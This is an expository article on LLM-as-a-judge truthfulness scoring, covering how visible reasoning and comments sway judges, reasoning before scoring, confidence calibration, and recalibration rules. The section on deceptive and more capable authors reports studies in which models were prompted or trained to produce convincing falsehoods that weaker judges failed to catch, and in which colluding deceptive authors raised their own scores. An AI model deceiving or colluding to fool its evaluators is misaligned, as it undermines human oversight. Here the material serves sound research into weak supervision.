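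In mathematics, the harm from showing a judge the reasoning is easy to miss if most of the answers are right. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K, so a judge that accepted all its answers would be correct 94% of the time. On a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems, seeing the reasoning lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% when Qwen3-8B was the judge and from 95.7% to 90.0% when GPT-4o was the judge.

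Whether a model judged an answer as its own made little difference in these tests. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them in the same reply and 61.7% when it judged them separately with the reasoning visible. Qwen3-32B accepted slightly fewer in the same reply, 79.5% compared with 83.9%. The models had actually chosen the answers they judged, so these results don't contradict the larger gaps in stated confidence.

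Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by changing the reasoning but not the answers. In one version, they added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, including one about the Earth taking 365 days to orbit the Sun. In another, they made one of the four false. The table shows the share of Natural Questions answers that each judge accepted. Of all the answers, 44.8% were correct.

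| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true, irrelevant sentences | One of the four false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Breaking the flow of the reasoning had a large effect on three of these judges, and adding a falsehood had little further effect. Position also mattered, since GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of the answers when the irrelevant sentences came at the end. Accepting fewer answers did not make the judgments better. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of answers when 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones because of sentences irrelevant to the question.

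Other people's opinions can also change a judge's scores. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate the truthfulness of the same short answers with and without comments from six simulated people. The judges gave their ratings, from 1 to 5, in a JSON field. On TruthfulQA, correct comments raised Mistral-7B's ratings and wrong ones lowered them. The comments had the opposite effect on four other judges, including GPT-4o, and hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's ratings. An analyst therefore can't correct for the comments by adjusting every judge's ratings by the same amount.

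Guerra and colleagues recommend having the judge rate the answer alone first, then checking whether the surrounding discussion changes the rating. The same approach would work for a claim presented with its author's argument. They also recommend testing each judge on answers already known to be right or wrong. In their test, four open judges who saw no comments or argument gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, so that the judges could check, the average rose to 4.90 for right answers and fell to 1.60 for wrong ones.

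### Deceptive and more capable authors

An author who wants to mislead can choose the details a judge is least able to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had models with 2 to 27 billion parameters answer questions under two prompts, one asking for informative answers and the other for false but extremely convincing ones. Judges with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters rated the answers from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the ratings were worse than random guessing at predicting which answers were honest.

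The judges gave numerical scores for the quality of each answer, not its truthfulness, and a detailed, confident falsehood can look like a high-quality answer. The researchers measured how well a logistic regression could predict honesty from these scores, so "worse than random guessing" does not necessarily mean an AUROC below 0.5. The judges were also very small. If the model writing the answers has 8 billion parameters, a judge 5 to 20 times smaller has only 0.4 to 1.6 billion. The result is a warning about judging more capable models, but it doesn't show that a large current judge would fail against a model five times its size.

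Qiu and colleagues propose an alternative called peer prediction, which never asks a model whether an answer is true. It needs several authors who answer the same question independently, and a separate model called the expert. The expert estimates how likely author B was to write B's answer, first without seeing author A's answer and then after seeing it. A scores well if its answer makes B's easier to predict:

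score of A's answer = average over the other authors B of [log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)]

Suppose the expert initially gives B's answer a probability of 0.02. If that rises to 0.08 after the expert reads A's answer, A scores log 4, or about 1.39. If it falls to 0.01, A scores log ½, or about −0.69. (Long answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The idea is that an honest, informative answer describes something in the world that also shaped the other answers. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often also guess where others will go wrong.

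Qiu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, an author can't expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The simplest version of the proof requires all the authors and experts to start with the same beliefs. Another version allows different beliefs but requires many authors and experts.

The method detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models that wrote the answers. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone must rely on witnesses, so honest testimony helps more, and dishonest testimony does more damage, than it would with a more capable juror. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, an honest answer from Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive answer from the same model on 78.5% of questions.

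Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. Retraining with a 0.135-billion-parameter expert restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining with ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

A stronger expert can make the method worse. In one test, the correlation between the method's scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Ordinary judges improved with size, from 0.04 at 0.135 billion parameters to 0.24 at 7 billion. A larger judge is therefore the better choice for honest mistakes, at least in this size range.

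Collusion can also raise the scores of deceptive answers. In a test with four authors and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the authors were deceptive. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this.

Peer prediction also gives only relative scores, so it can rank answers to a question but can't give the probability that a claim is true. It was least reliable on general knowledge, which fact-checkers often handle. The correlation between average score and accuracy was −0.56 in general knowledge, compared with 0.80 in mathematics.

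## What changes when the judge reasons before scoring

Reasoning before scoring lets a judge work through a claim, but it also makes the score depend on whichever argument the judge writes. Direct evidence on truthfulness is limited and comes from 2023 GPT models. It suggests that reasoning lowered GPT-4's scores for both true and false claims. It does not show that reasoning separates the two better than raising the cut-off would.

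### One run, one argument

A judge that writes only a number has to go from the claim to the score in a single step, while one that writes an analysis first can write down a date or a definition and use it in everything it writes afterwards. To check a claim that a law passed three years after a treaty, for instance, it can write down both years and subtract.

When the judge reasons first, its score depends on what it assumes in its reasoning. Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the statement "There are 63 million abortions a year in this country", and it assumed that the country was the United States. They also gave it a statement that images showed how climate change had destroyed Greenland's ice sheet and harmed a polar bear. GPT-4 had no access to the images but assumed they showed what the statement described. It gave the statement a score of 70, although PolitiFact had rated it false.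 One of the researchers read 50 such explanations and found that the score was consistent with the explanation in every case.

At a temperature above 0, another run on the same claim may follow another argument. To see how much this matters, let m be the mean score over all possible runs, and m(R) the mean over runs that share the analysis R. For a run that writes the score s:

s − m = (s − m(R)) + (m(R) − m)

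Now square both sides and average over all runs. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because s − m(R) averages to zero within each analysis. That leaves:

total variance = average variance within a line of argument + variance between the means of the lines of argument

Suppose 70% of runs follow an argument that ends at 85 or 95, equally often, and 30% follow one that ends at 15 or 25, also equally often. The mean scores for the two arguments are 90 and 20, and the overall mean is 69, a score that no run produces. The variance within each argument is 25, and the variance between them is 0.7 × 21² + 0.3 × 49², or 1,029. Nearly all of the total variance of 1,054 therefore comes from which argument a run follows. The standard deviation is 32.5 points.

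A single run doesn't show how much the score varies from one analysis to another. After any one analysis, the token probabilities are split between two scores ten points apart, with a standard deviation of 5, but the expected score is either 90 or 20 depending on which analysis the judge wrote. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the scores look stable only because the judge repeats the same argument nearly every time.

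Asking for the number alone may not recover the 69 either. The judge then assigns probabilities to the scores without writing an argument, and those probabilities may differ from how often it would reach each score after writing one.

### Sharper scores for response quality

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how much reasoning narrows the spread of probabilities across scores. Its judges rated chatbot responses from 1 to 9 for quality, not truth. Each judge rated a better and a worse response to the same prompt, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. The judge got 1 point for rating the better response higher and 0.5 for a tie.

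On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original scale). Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

The judges wrote each explanation at temperature 0, so 0.039 is the spread that remains after a single explanation. The experiment didn't measure how far other explanations would have moved the score, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o's ratings had become more certain overall.

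The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs in the right order when the judge rated each response separately.

| Judge | Most likely score, reasoning first | Most likely score, no reasoning | Expected score, reasoning first | Expected score, no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
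| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average for the most likely score and by 6.5 points for the expected score. The expected score gained more because it captures slight preferences that the most likely score ignores. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score favoured the better response 69% of the time. After the judge writes an explanation, nearly all the probability is on one number, so averaging over the possible scores adds little information.

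Across the paper's two datasets, judges did better without reasoning than when they reasoned first in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the expected score. These comparisons include prompts in which the judge scored both responses together. They are weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments would be, because they reuse the same two datasets and four judges, and three of the judges are small.

Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's performance. With expected scores, it did 0.6 points better without reasoning on RewardBench and 0.4 points worse on MT-Bench. When the researchers used only its most likely score, reasoning helped by 1.1 points on one dataset and 1.4 on the other, so the results slightly favour reasoning for a strong judge whose token probabilities are hidden.

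Reasoning also mostly helped when the judge named the better of two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to choose without an explanation, even with its answer probabilities averaged. The researchers suggest that comparing two responses directly is harder for a judge than rating one at a time. Truthfulness judges usually see one claim at a time, so their task is closer to rating responses separately.

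In the separate ratings, all four judges had better expected scores without an explanation, even on the part of RewardBench that tests reasoning. Llama reached 81.9% without one and 70.2% with one.

### Truthfulness scores with and without an analysis

Pelrine and colleagues compared three prompts for getting a truthfulness score from GPT-4. One asked for the number alone, one asked for the number followed by an explanation, and one told the model to present a thorough analysis before stating its score. They tested two versions of GPT-4, though not every combination of prompt and version. The table shows accuracy on LIAR and macro F1 on the newer PolitiFact statements, both with a cut-off of 50.

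| GPT-4 version | Prompt | Accuracy on LIAR | Macro F1 on newer statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Number only | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| March 2023 | Analysis, then number | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| June 2023 | Number, then explanation | 62.9% | not reported |
| June 2023 | Analysis, then number | 64.9% | 65.3% |

Judges did better in each direct comparison when they gave their analysis before their answer. On a third dataset, of news articles, analyzing first raised the March version's macro F1 by only 1.4 points when it sorted English articles into three classes, and by 0.6 points when it used four.

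A gain at a fixed cut-off of 50 may arise because the analysis pushes true and false claims further apart, or because it lowers all the scores and 50 becomes a better cut-off. As described earlier, moving the cut-off for the number-only scores to 71 gave 68.2% on LIAR. That is within 0.2 points of the analysis-first prompt, a difference of two or three statements out of 1,267. A downward shift could therefore account for the whole gain on LIAR.

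Rivera and colleagues ran the same analysis-first prompt on LIAR and reported both AUROC and accuracy. For the March version of GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.667 and the accuracy was 67.0%. The two measures are within 1.2 points of each other in all six of their combinations of prompt and model. This suggests that they computed AUROC from true-or-false verdicts at the cut-off instead of from the full scores, which would normally give a higher AUROC.

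If so, by the two-value formula, an AUROC of 0.667 means that GPT-4's acceptance rate was 33 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. Combining this with the accuracy and LIAR's mix of labels gives the approximate shares below. They could be off by several points, partly because some replies contained no number.

| Prompt, March 2023 version of GPT-4 | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Difference |
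| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number only | 91% | 69% | 22 points |
| Analysis, then number | about 69% | about 36% | 33 points |
| Chain-of-thought analysis, then number | about 64% | about 40% | 25 points |

Scores for both true and false statements fell when GPT-4 wrote an analysis first, and the share passing a cut-off of 50 fell more for false statements. But raising the cut-off to 71 for the number-only scores separates true from false at least as well. Accuracy and F1 at that cut-off imply that the shares of true and false statements passing it differ by roughly 35 percentage points. These figures suggest that the analysis lowered scores overall without improving discrimination. Comparing AUROCs computed from the full scores under both prompts would settle the question, but neither paper reports one for the number-only prompt.

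Recentring is still useful to someone who can't tune a cut-off because they have no labelled claims, but the added reasoning costs more. Pelrine and colleagues paid about $3 to score LIAR's test set when the model gave only a number, and $23 when it wrote an analysis first.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as whether it asked for an analysis. The last row of the table shows a prompt by Rivera and colleagues that asked for "a Chain of Thoughts (CoT) analysis" and then a score in square brackets. Compared with the other reasoning prompt, it lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 62.5% for the March version of GPT-4 and from 63.2% to 54.0% for GPT-3.5, but raised it by 1.2 points for the June version of GPT-4. Both prompts put the reasoning first, so these changes come from the wording or from chance.

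The two papers also reported different results for the same prompt. With the analysis-first prompt, the June version of GPT-4 was right 64.9% of the time in one paper and 57.3% in the other. More than a fifth of the replies behind the lower figure had no numerical score, and the papers may have handled such replies differently. The 7.6-point gap is more than twice the 3.5 points the March version gained from adding an analysis.

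### Conflicting results on stated confidence

More studies have examined how reasoning affects a model's confidence in its own answers, and they appear to disagree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 settings. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made a model more overconfident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that reasoning disturbs the confidence score a model states.

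Only some of this is a real conflict, because the experiments varied different things.

| Study | What the model rated | What the researchers varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoon and colleagues | Its own answer, after reasoning | Whether the model had training in long reasoning |
| Lacombe and colleagues | How confident experts are in a given statement | How long one model could reason |
| Miao and Ungar | Its chance of solving a problem, before solving it | Whether the prompt also asked for the solution |

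Miao and Ungar's result is the easiest to reconcile, because their models did no reasoning before giving a confidence rating. Their combined prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and then a worked solution. They also took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

One direction in the model's hidden states separated high stated confidence from low, and another separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between these two directions reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution.

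So the prospect of a second task changed how the model represented confidence, at least in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is a reason to ask for a rating in its own call, but it isn't evidence for or against having a judge write an analysis first. Miao and Ungar's remedy uses a separate call, in which they adjust the hidden states to match an estimate of accuracy learned from labelled questions. On maths problems, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11.

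### What kind of reasoning helps

In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, both the models trained to reason and the ordinary models wrote out their reasoning before stating a confidence. The 33 wins in 36 settings therefore come from comparing two kinds of reasoning model output, one from models trained to reason and one from ordinary models. Six models trained to reason, each with about 32 billion parameters, answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". A setting counted as a win only if the reasoning model did better on all three measures, the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC.

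The printed results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to the last digit, so one set looks like a copying error. The total therefore deserves slightly less weight, but the remaining comparisons still support the same conclusion.

The difference was large for calibration and smaller for discrimination. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.129 and an AUROC of 0.769. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version trained on a stronger model's reasoning, had an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.782. The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly. Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its answers in the top two bands, while the reasoning version used more of the scale.

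Yoon and colleagues then edited that model's reasoning to find out which part produced the effect. In one version they used GPT-4.1 to remove hedging phrases such as "maybe", and in another to remove every passage that explored an alternative or doubled back. In other versions they cut the model's explicit assessment of its confidence, or all the reasoning.

| Reasoning left in place | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
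| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or doubling back | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

NonambigQA is a harder set of factual questions. On both sets, reasoning that argued only for the final answer still ranked the answers better than no reasoning did. But it barely reduced overconfidence, since the ECE is about the same in the last two rows. Considering alternatives brought the confidence down to a realistic level.

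This fits the variance argument. When a judge considers a rival argument within its analysis, some of the disagreement that would otherwise appear between runs can influence the score of a single run. A judge that had weighed both arguments in the earlier example could write 69. (The comparison with no reasoning is a little unfair, because cutting off a model trained to reason puts it in a situation it rarely met in training.)

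Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help ordinary models. When Yoon and colleagues interrupted these models at ten points in their reasoning, the models' Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning and worse at the end. Adding three worked examples of longer, self-questioning reasoning to the prompt did help. With them, GLM-4-32B's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

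Hedging in the text is an unreliable sign of what the model computes internally. In the table, removing the hedges made the confidences too high but better at ranking the answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively each reasoning step was worded with estimates of the model's internal confidence. Training in reasoning did not by itself bring the two closer. The internal estimates also disagreed with each other. For QwQ's reasoning on a set of very hard expert questions, three estimation methods gave averages of 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61. The wording was rated 0.55 for decisiveness, and 11% of the answers were right.

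### Longer reasoning and factual questions

The test by Lacombe and colleagues is closer to truthfulness scoring in one respect, because the model rated statements it hadn't written. They took 300 sentences, none of them simply false, from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors mark many findings with a confidence level. Models then had to guess each sentence's level, from "low" to "very high".

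Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 41.7% of sentences when it could not reason. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0%, or ten more sentences out of 300, with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. So the paper's statement that more reasoning consistently harms calibration is too strong, although accuracy did look worse in the middle of the range than at either end.

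Reasoning also raised the ratings. Gemini's average was 6% above the experts' average without reasoning and 21.3% above it with 384 tokens of reasoning. In a similar test on whether substances cause cancer, the gap grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. GPT-4's ratings of political statements shifted in the opposite direction, so reasoning can't be assumed to make a judge stricter.

The task may depend more on attention to wording than on knowledge. Instead of labeling the sentences one by one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program was right 40.7% of the time, one percentage point below Gemini without reasoning. If wording is the best clue, a longer argument about climate science could easily lead a model away from it.

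Access to search made far more difference than reasoning did, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 88.3%. That figure should be read with the same caution as the PolitiFact results, because the published reports print the confidence level right after each sentence, where a search could find it.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the kind of question. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with related models trained to reason. Every model again reasoned before stating its confidence. AIME is a mathematics competition, and SimpleQA asks for obscure facts.

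| Model | ECE, AIME | AUROC, AIME | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 |

R1-Distill-Qwen was trained on examples of reasoning, and Skywork was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than the Qwen models.

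Reasoning training improved every measure on mathematics. On obscure facts, it barely changed discrimination, but it made the level of confidence worse in R1-Distill-Qwen and better in DeepSeek-R1. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but reasoning won't supply an obscure date it never learned. Discrimination improved more on FreshQA, a set of factual questions about current events, where AUROC rose from 0.732 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.789 for Skywork.

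Yoon and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, but Zeng and colleagues found it worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on SimpleQA. Both studies compared the same two models, so the conflict must come from the questions or the prompts, not from training. The questions are the more likely cause, because Yoon and colleagues tried several ways of asking for confidence and got similar results with all of them. Qwen2.5-32B answered 72% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 5% of the SimpleQA questions.

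Calibration on SimpleQA worsened partly because the reasoning models rarely declined to answer. Across the two factual sets, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left only 76. But on the questions both models attempted, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still had the higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.640 compared with 0.591.

The effect of reasoning length doesn't follow a simple rule. When Yoon and colleagues made models reason longer by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve. Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence and lower accuracy, but harder questions invite longer reasoning, so this pattern can't show how extra length would affect the answer to any one question. Lacombe and colleagues varied the length on the same questions, but tested only one model.

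The remaining disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. The harm that Lacombe and colleagues report is mainly a rise in the average rating, which could leave the ranking of statements unchanged. For a truthfulness judge, the safest reading is that reasoning can raise or lower scores a good deal, but improves their ranking mainly when assessing the claim requires working something out.

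### Writing the prompt and choosing the number of runs

With a small judge whose token probabilities are available, the best starting point is the expected score without reasoning, which takes one or two tokens per claim. With a capable judge that returns only text, asking for an analysis before the score is probably better, especially for claims that involve arithmetic, dates or several parts. Adding the analysis shifts the scores, so each prompt needs its own cut-off.

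An analysis that argues for one verdict leaves the judge as exposed to overconfidence as no analysis at all, if the results on stated confidence carry over. A prompt can ask for the other side:

> Set out the best evidence that the statement is true and the best evidence that it is false. Note anything you had to assume about who, where or when. Then weigh the evidence and give your score.

None of these studies tested such a prompt on truthfulness scores, but inviting doubt improved calibration for three of the four judges in the probe study described earlier. The judge should write its own analysis, since Tu and colleagues found that another model's reasoning can make judges accept far more wrong answers. Extra tasks, such as suggesting improvements, are better left to a separate call.

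For models with an adjustable reasoning budget, a small test on labelled claims should compare no reasoning, a short budget and a long one. If the judge lacks the facts, spending money on search will probably help more than spending it on longer reasoning.

Several runs are the direct remedy for a score that hangs on one argument, and for the run-to-run variation that Girrbach and colleagues found. The temperature has to be above 0, or the runs will mostly repeat each other. For n independent runs:

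variance of the average score = (variance within + variance between) ÷ n

In the example with a total variance of 1,054, averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation from 32.5 points to 14.5, and averaging ten reduces it to 10.3. If token probabilities are available after each argument, averaging the expected scores also removes the variance within each argument. That would hardly help in this example, because almost all the variance is between arguments.

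The average is a better summary than the most common score or the median. In the example, there is an 84% chance that the median of five runs would come from the argument that favours the claim, and the result would then not reflect the minority view.

Averaging scores over several runs can also help separate true claims from false ones. Suppose every true claim scores 90 in 70% of runs and 20 in the rest, while every false claim scores 90 in 30% of runs and 20 in the rest. A single run gives an AUROC of 0.70. Averaging three runs gives 0.84, five gives 0.90 and ten gives 0.97. Real judges will gain less, because they misjudge some claims in every run. If GPT-4 always takes the polar bear's picture at face value, the average of ten runs will still be too high.

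The individual scores are worth keeping along with their average. Five scores all near 69 suggest that the claim is partly right or weakly supported. A mixture of 90s and 20s means the verdict depends on an assumption, which a person can often find by comparing two of the analyses.

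## Turning a score into a probability

An analyst can read a score of 90 as a 90% chance of truth only if the judge is well calibrated. Models' raw scores rarely are, and the direction of the error depends on how hard the material is. With a set of claims already labelled true or false, the analyst can fit a rule that converts scores into probabilities, but the rule may fail on claims unlike those in the set.

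### How far the raw numbers miss

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. The table shows averages over the eleven models for four of the sets.

| Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Difference |
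| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

Accuracy falls by more than 35 points from the easiest set to the hardest, while confidence falls by only 7, so the models are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Seven of the models solved 29% to 45% of the logic puzzles, but their average confidences were between 64% and 90%. Subtracting nine points from every confidence would remove the average error but make the models more underconfident on easy questions.

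The four sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The real chance comes from American life tables. With a one-year margin, the models overestimated their chance of being right, stating 34.2% on average when the real chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they underestimated it, stating 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%. Some models appeared to recall values from the tables, but the pattern remained when the researchers left those answers out.

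One set comes close to truthfulness scoring, because the models rated answers they hadn't written. Each of its 1,790 items had a short passage, a question and an answer, and 52% of the answers were right. The average rating was 54% for OpenAI's o3, 76% for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a rating of 90 can't mean the same thing from all three. The prompt also described the answers as the models' own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found raises ratings. A plain fact-checking prompt might therefore produce less overconfidence.

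Judges are also overconfident when they compare two responses. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, each with one correct response and one that is subtly wrong. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%, and the ECE of the judges' stated confidence from 0.74 down to 0.12. Confidence seems to have varied much less than accuracy, so the better judges had lower ECEs mostly because they were right more often. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a judge's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE. For 13 of the 14 models, that sum is between 82% and 95%.

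An accuracy of 20% is far below chance, so the marking presumably counted ties or inconsistent verdicts as errors. That would make the weakest judges look more overconfident than a plain two-way test would. GPT-4o's stated confidence was better calibrated than the two alternatives, with an ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.45 for token probabilities and 0.47 for the share of ten runs that agreed.

### What ECE can hide

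The ECE is especially sensitive to the choice of groups when a judge uses only two or three values. As Dai and Wang point out, most groups are then empty or nearly empty, and a small change in the number of groups can move many items into a different group at once.

Suppose a judge gives half of the claims a score of 85, and 90% of those are true, and gives the other half a score of 100, and 92% of those are true. With five bands of equal width, all the claims fall in the top band. Their average score is 92.5 and 91% are true, so the ECE is 0.015. With ten bands, the two scores fall in separate bands, where they differ from the percentage of true claims by 5 and 8 points, and the ECE is 0.065. The ECE is lower with five bands because the underconfidence at 85 and the overconfidence at 100 partly cancel out. For a judge that uses so few scores, it is simpler to report the share of true claims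 at each one.

Small groups cause a different error. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 20 claims a score of 80, the share that are true will still differ from 80% by about 7 points on average, by chance alone. ECE includes this gap, so a judge tested on few claims looks less well calibrated than it is.

ECE can still rank methods on the same data when the differences are large. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a model's published confidences with two recalibrated versions under five grouping rules. The ECE of the published confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 across the rules, but it was the highest of the three under every rule.

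A low ECE also doesn't show that the numbers are informative. The Brier score makes this visible, because it splits into three parts (exactly so if all the items in a group have the same score):

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + f × (1 − f)

Here f is the overall share of items that are right, or of claims that are true. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's score and its observed share. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's observed share and f, so it is high when the scores sort items into groups with very different shares. A judge that gives every item a score of f has zero miscalibration and zero resolution.

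Some models' stated confidence comes close to that. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. In nine of ten settings, their stated confidence never exceeded 50% after recalibration. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a consensus-based signal, but only half the resolution. The consensus signal had the better Brier score, at 0.147 (0.008 reliability − 0.064 resolution + 0.202 uncertainty).

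### Fitting a rule on labelled claims

Recalibration starts with claims that people have already labelled true or false. Suppose a judge rates 100 true and 100 false claims, using six different scores. The simplest rule, a table of observed frequencies, replaces each score with the share of claims with that score that are true. The last two columns show the results of two other rules for the same claims.

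| Score | True claims | False claims | Observed share true | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 60 | 15 | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 80 | 15 | 10 | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| 60 | 6 | 14 | 30% | 48% | 35% |
| 50 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 6 | 19 | 24% | 19% | 24% |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 14% | 12% | 14% |

A table of frequencies requires no assumptions about the judge, but it needs many labeled claims at every score. The 80% in the top row is based on 75 claims and has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. The shares for 50 and 60 are based on 20 claims each, with margins of about 20 points, so the apparent dip at 60 may be due to chance. The table also has no entry for a score of 70.

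Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, the same logistic curve that statisticians use to predict yes-or-no outcomes:

probability of truth = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × score ÷ 100 + b)))

A program chooses a and b to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For these 200 claims, a is 3.44 and b is −2.125. A score of 95 gives 3.44 × 0.95 − 2.125, or 1.143, which the curve converts to 76%. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs fewer labels than the table, and it covers every score from 0 to 100. If the true relation isn't S-shaped, the curve will be wrong for some scores no matter how many labels there are.

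Temperature scaling is simpler still. It treats the score as a probability p, converts it into log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), divides them by a single fitted number T, and converts the result back to a score. With T = 2, a score of 95 becomes 81 and a score of 5 becomes 19. A score of 50 always stays at 50, so temperature scaling can't correct a judge that is too generous overall. GPT-4 was too generous on LIAR, where its best cut-off was 71.

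Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of truth. Starting from the lowest score, it compares each observed share of true claims with the share at the next lower score. If the share drops, it merges the two groups and uses their combined share, repeating until no drops remain. In the example, the share falls from 40% at a score of 50 to 30% at 60, so the two groups merge into one with 14 true claims out of 40, or 35%. The result is a step function that can follow any rising shape, but with few labels it also follows chance variation. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.143 to 0.108, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.073.

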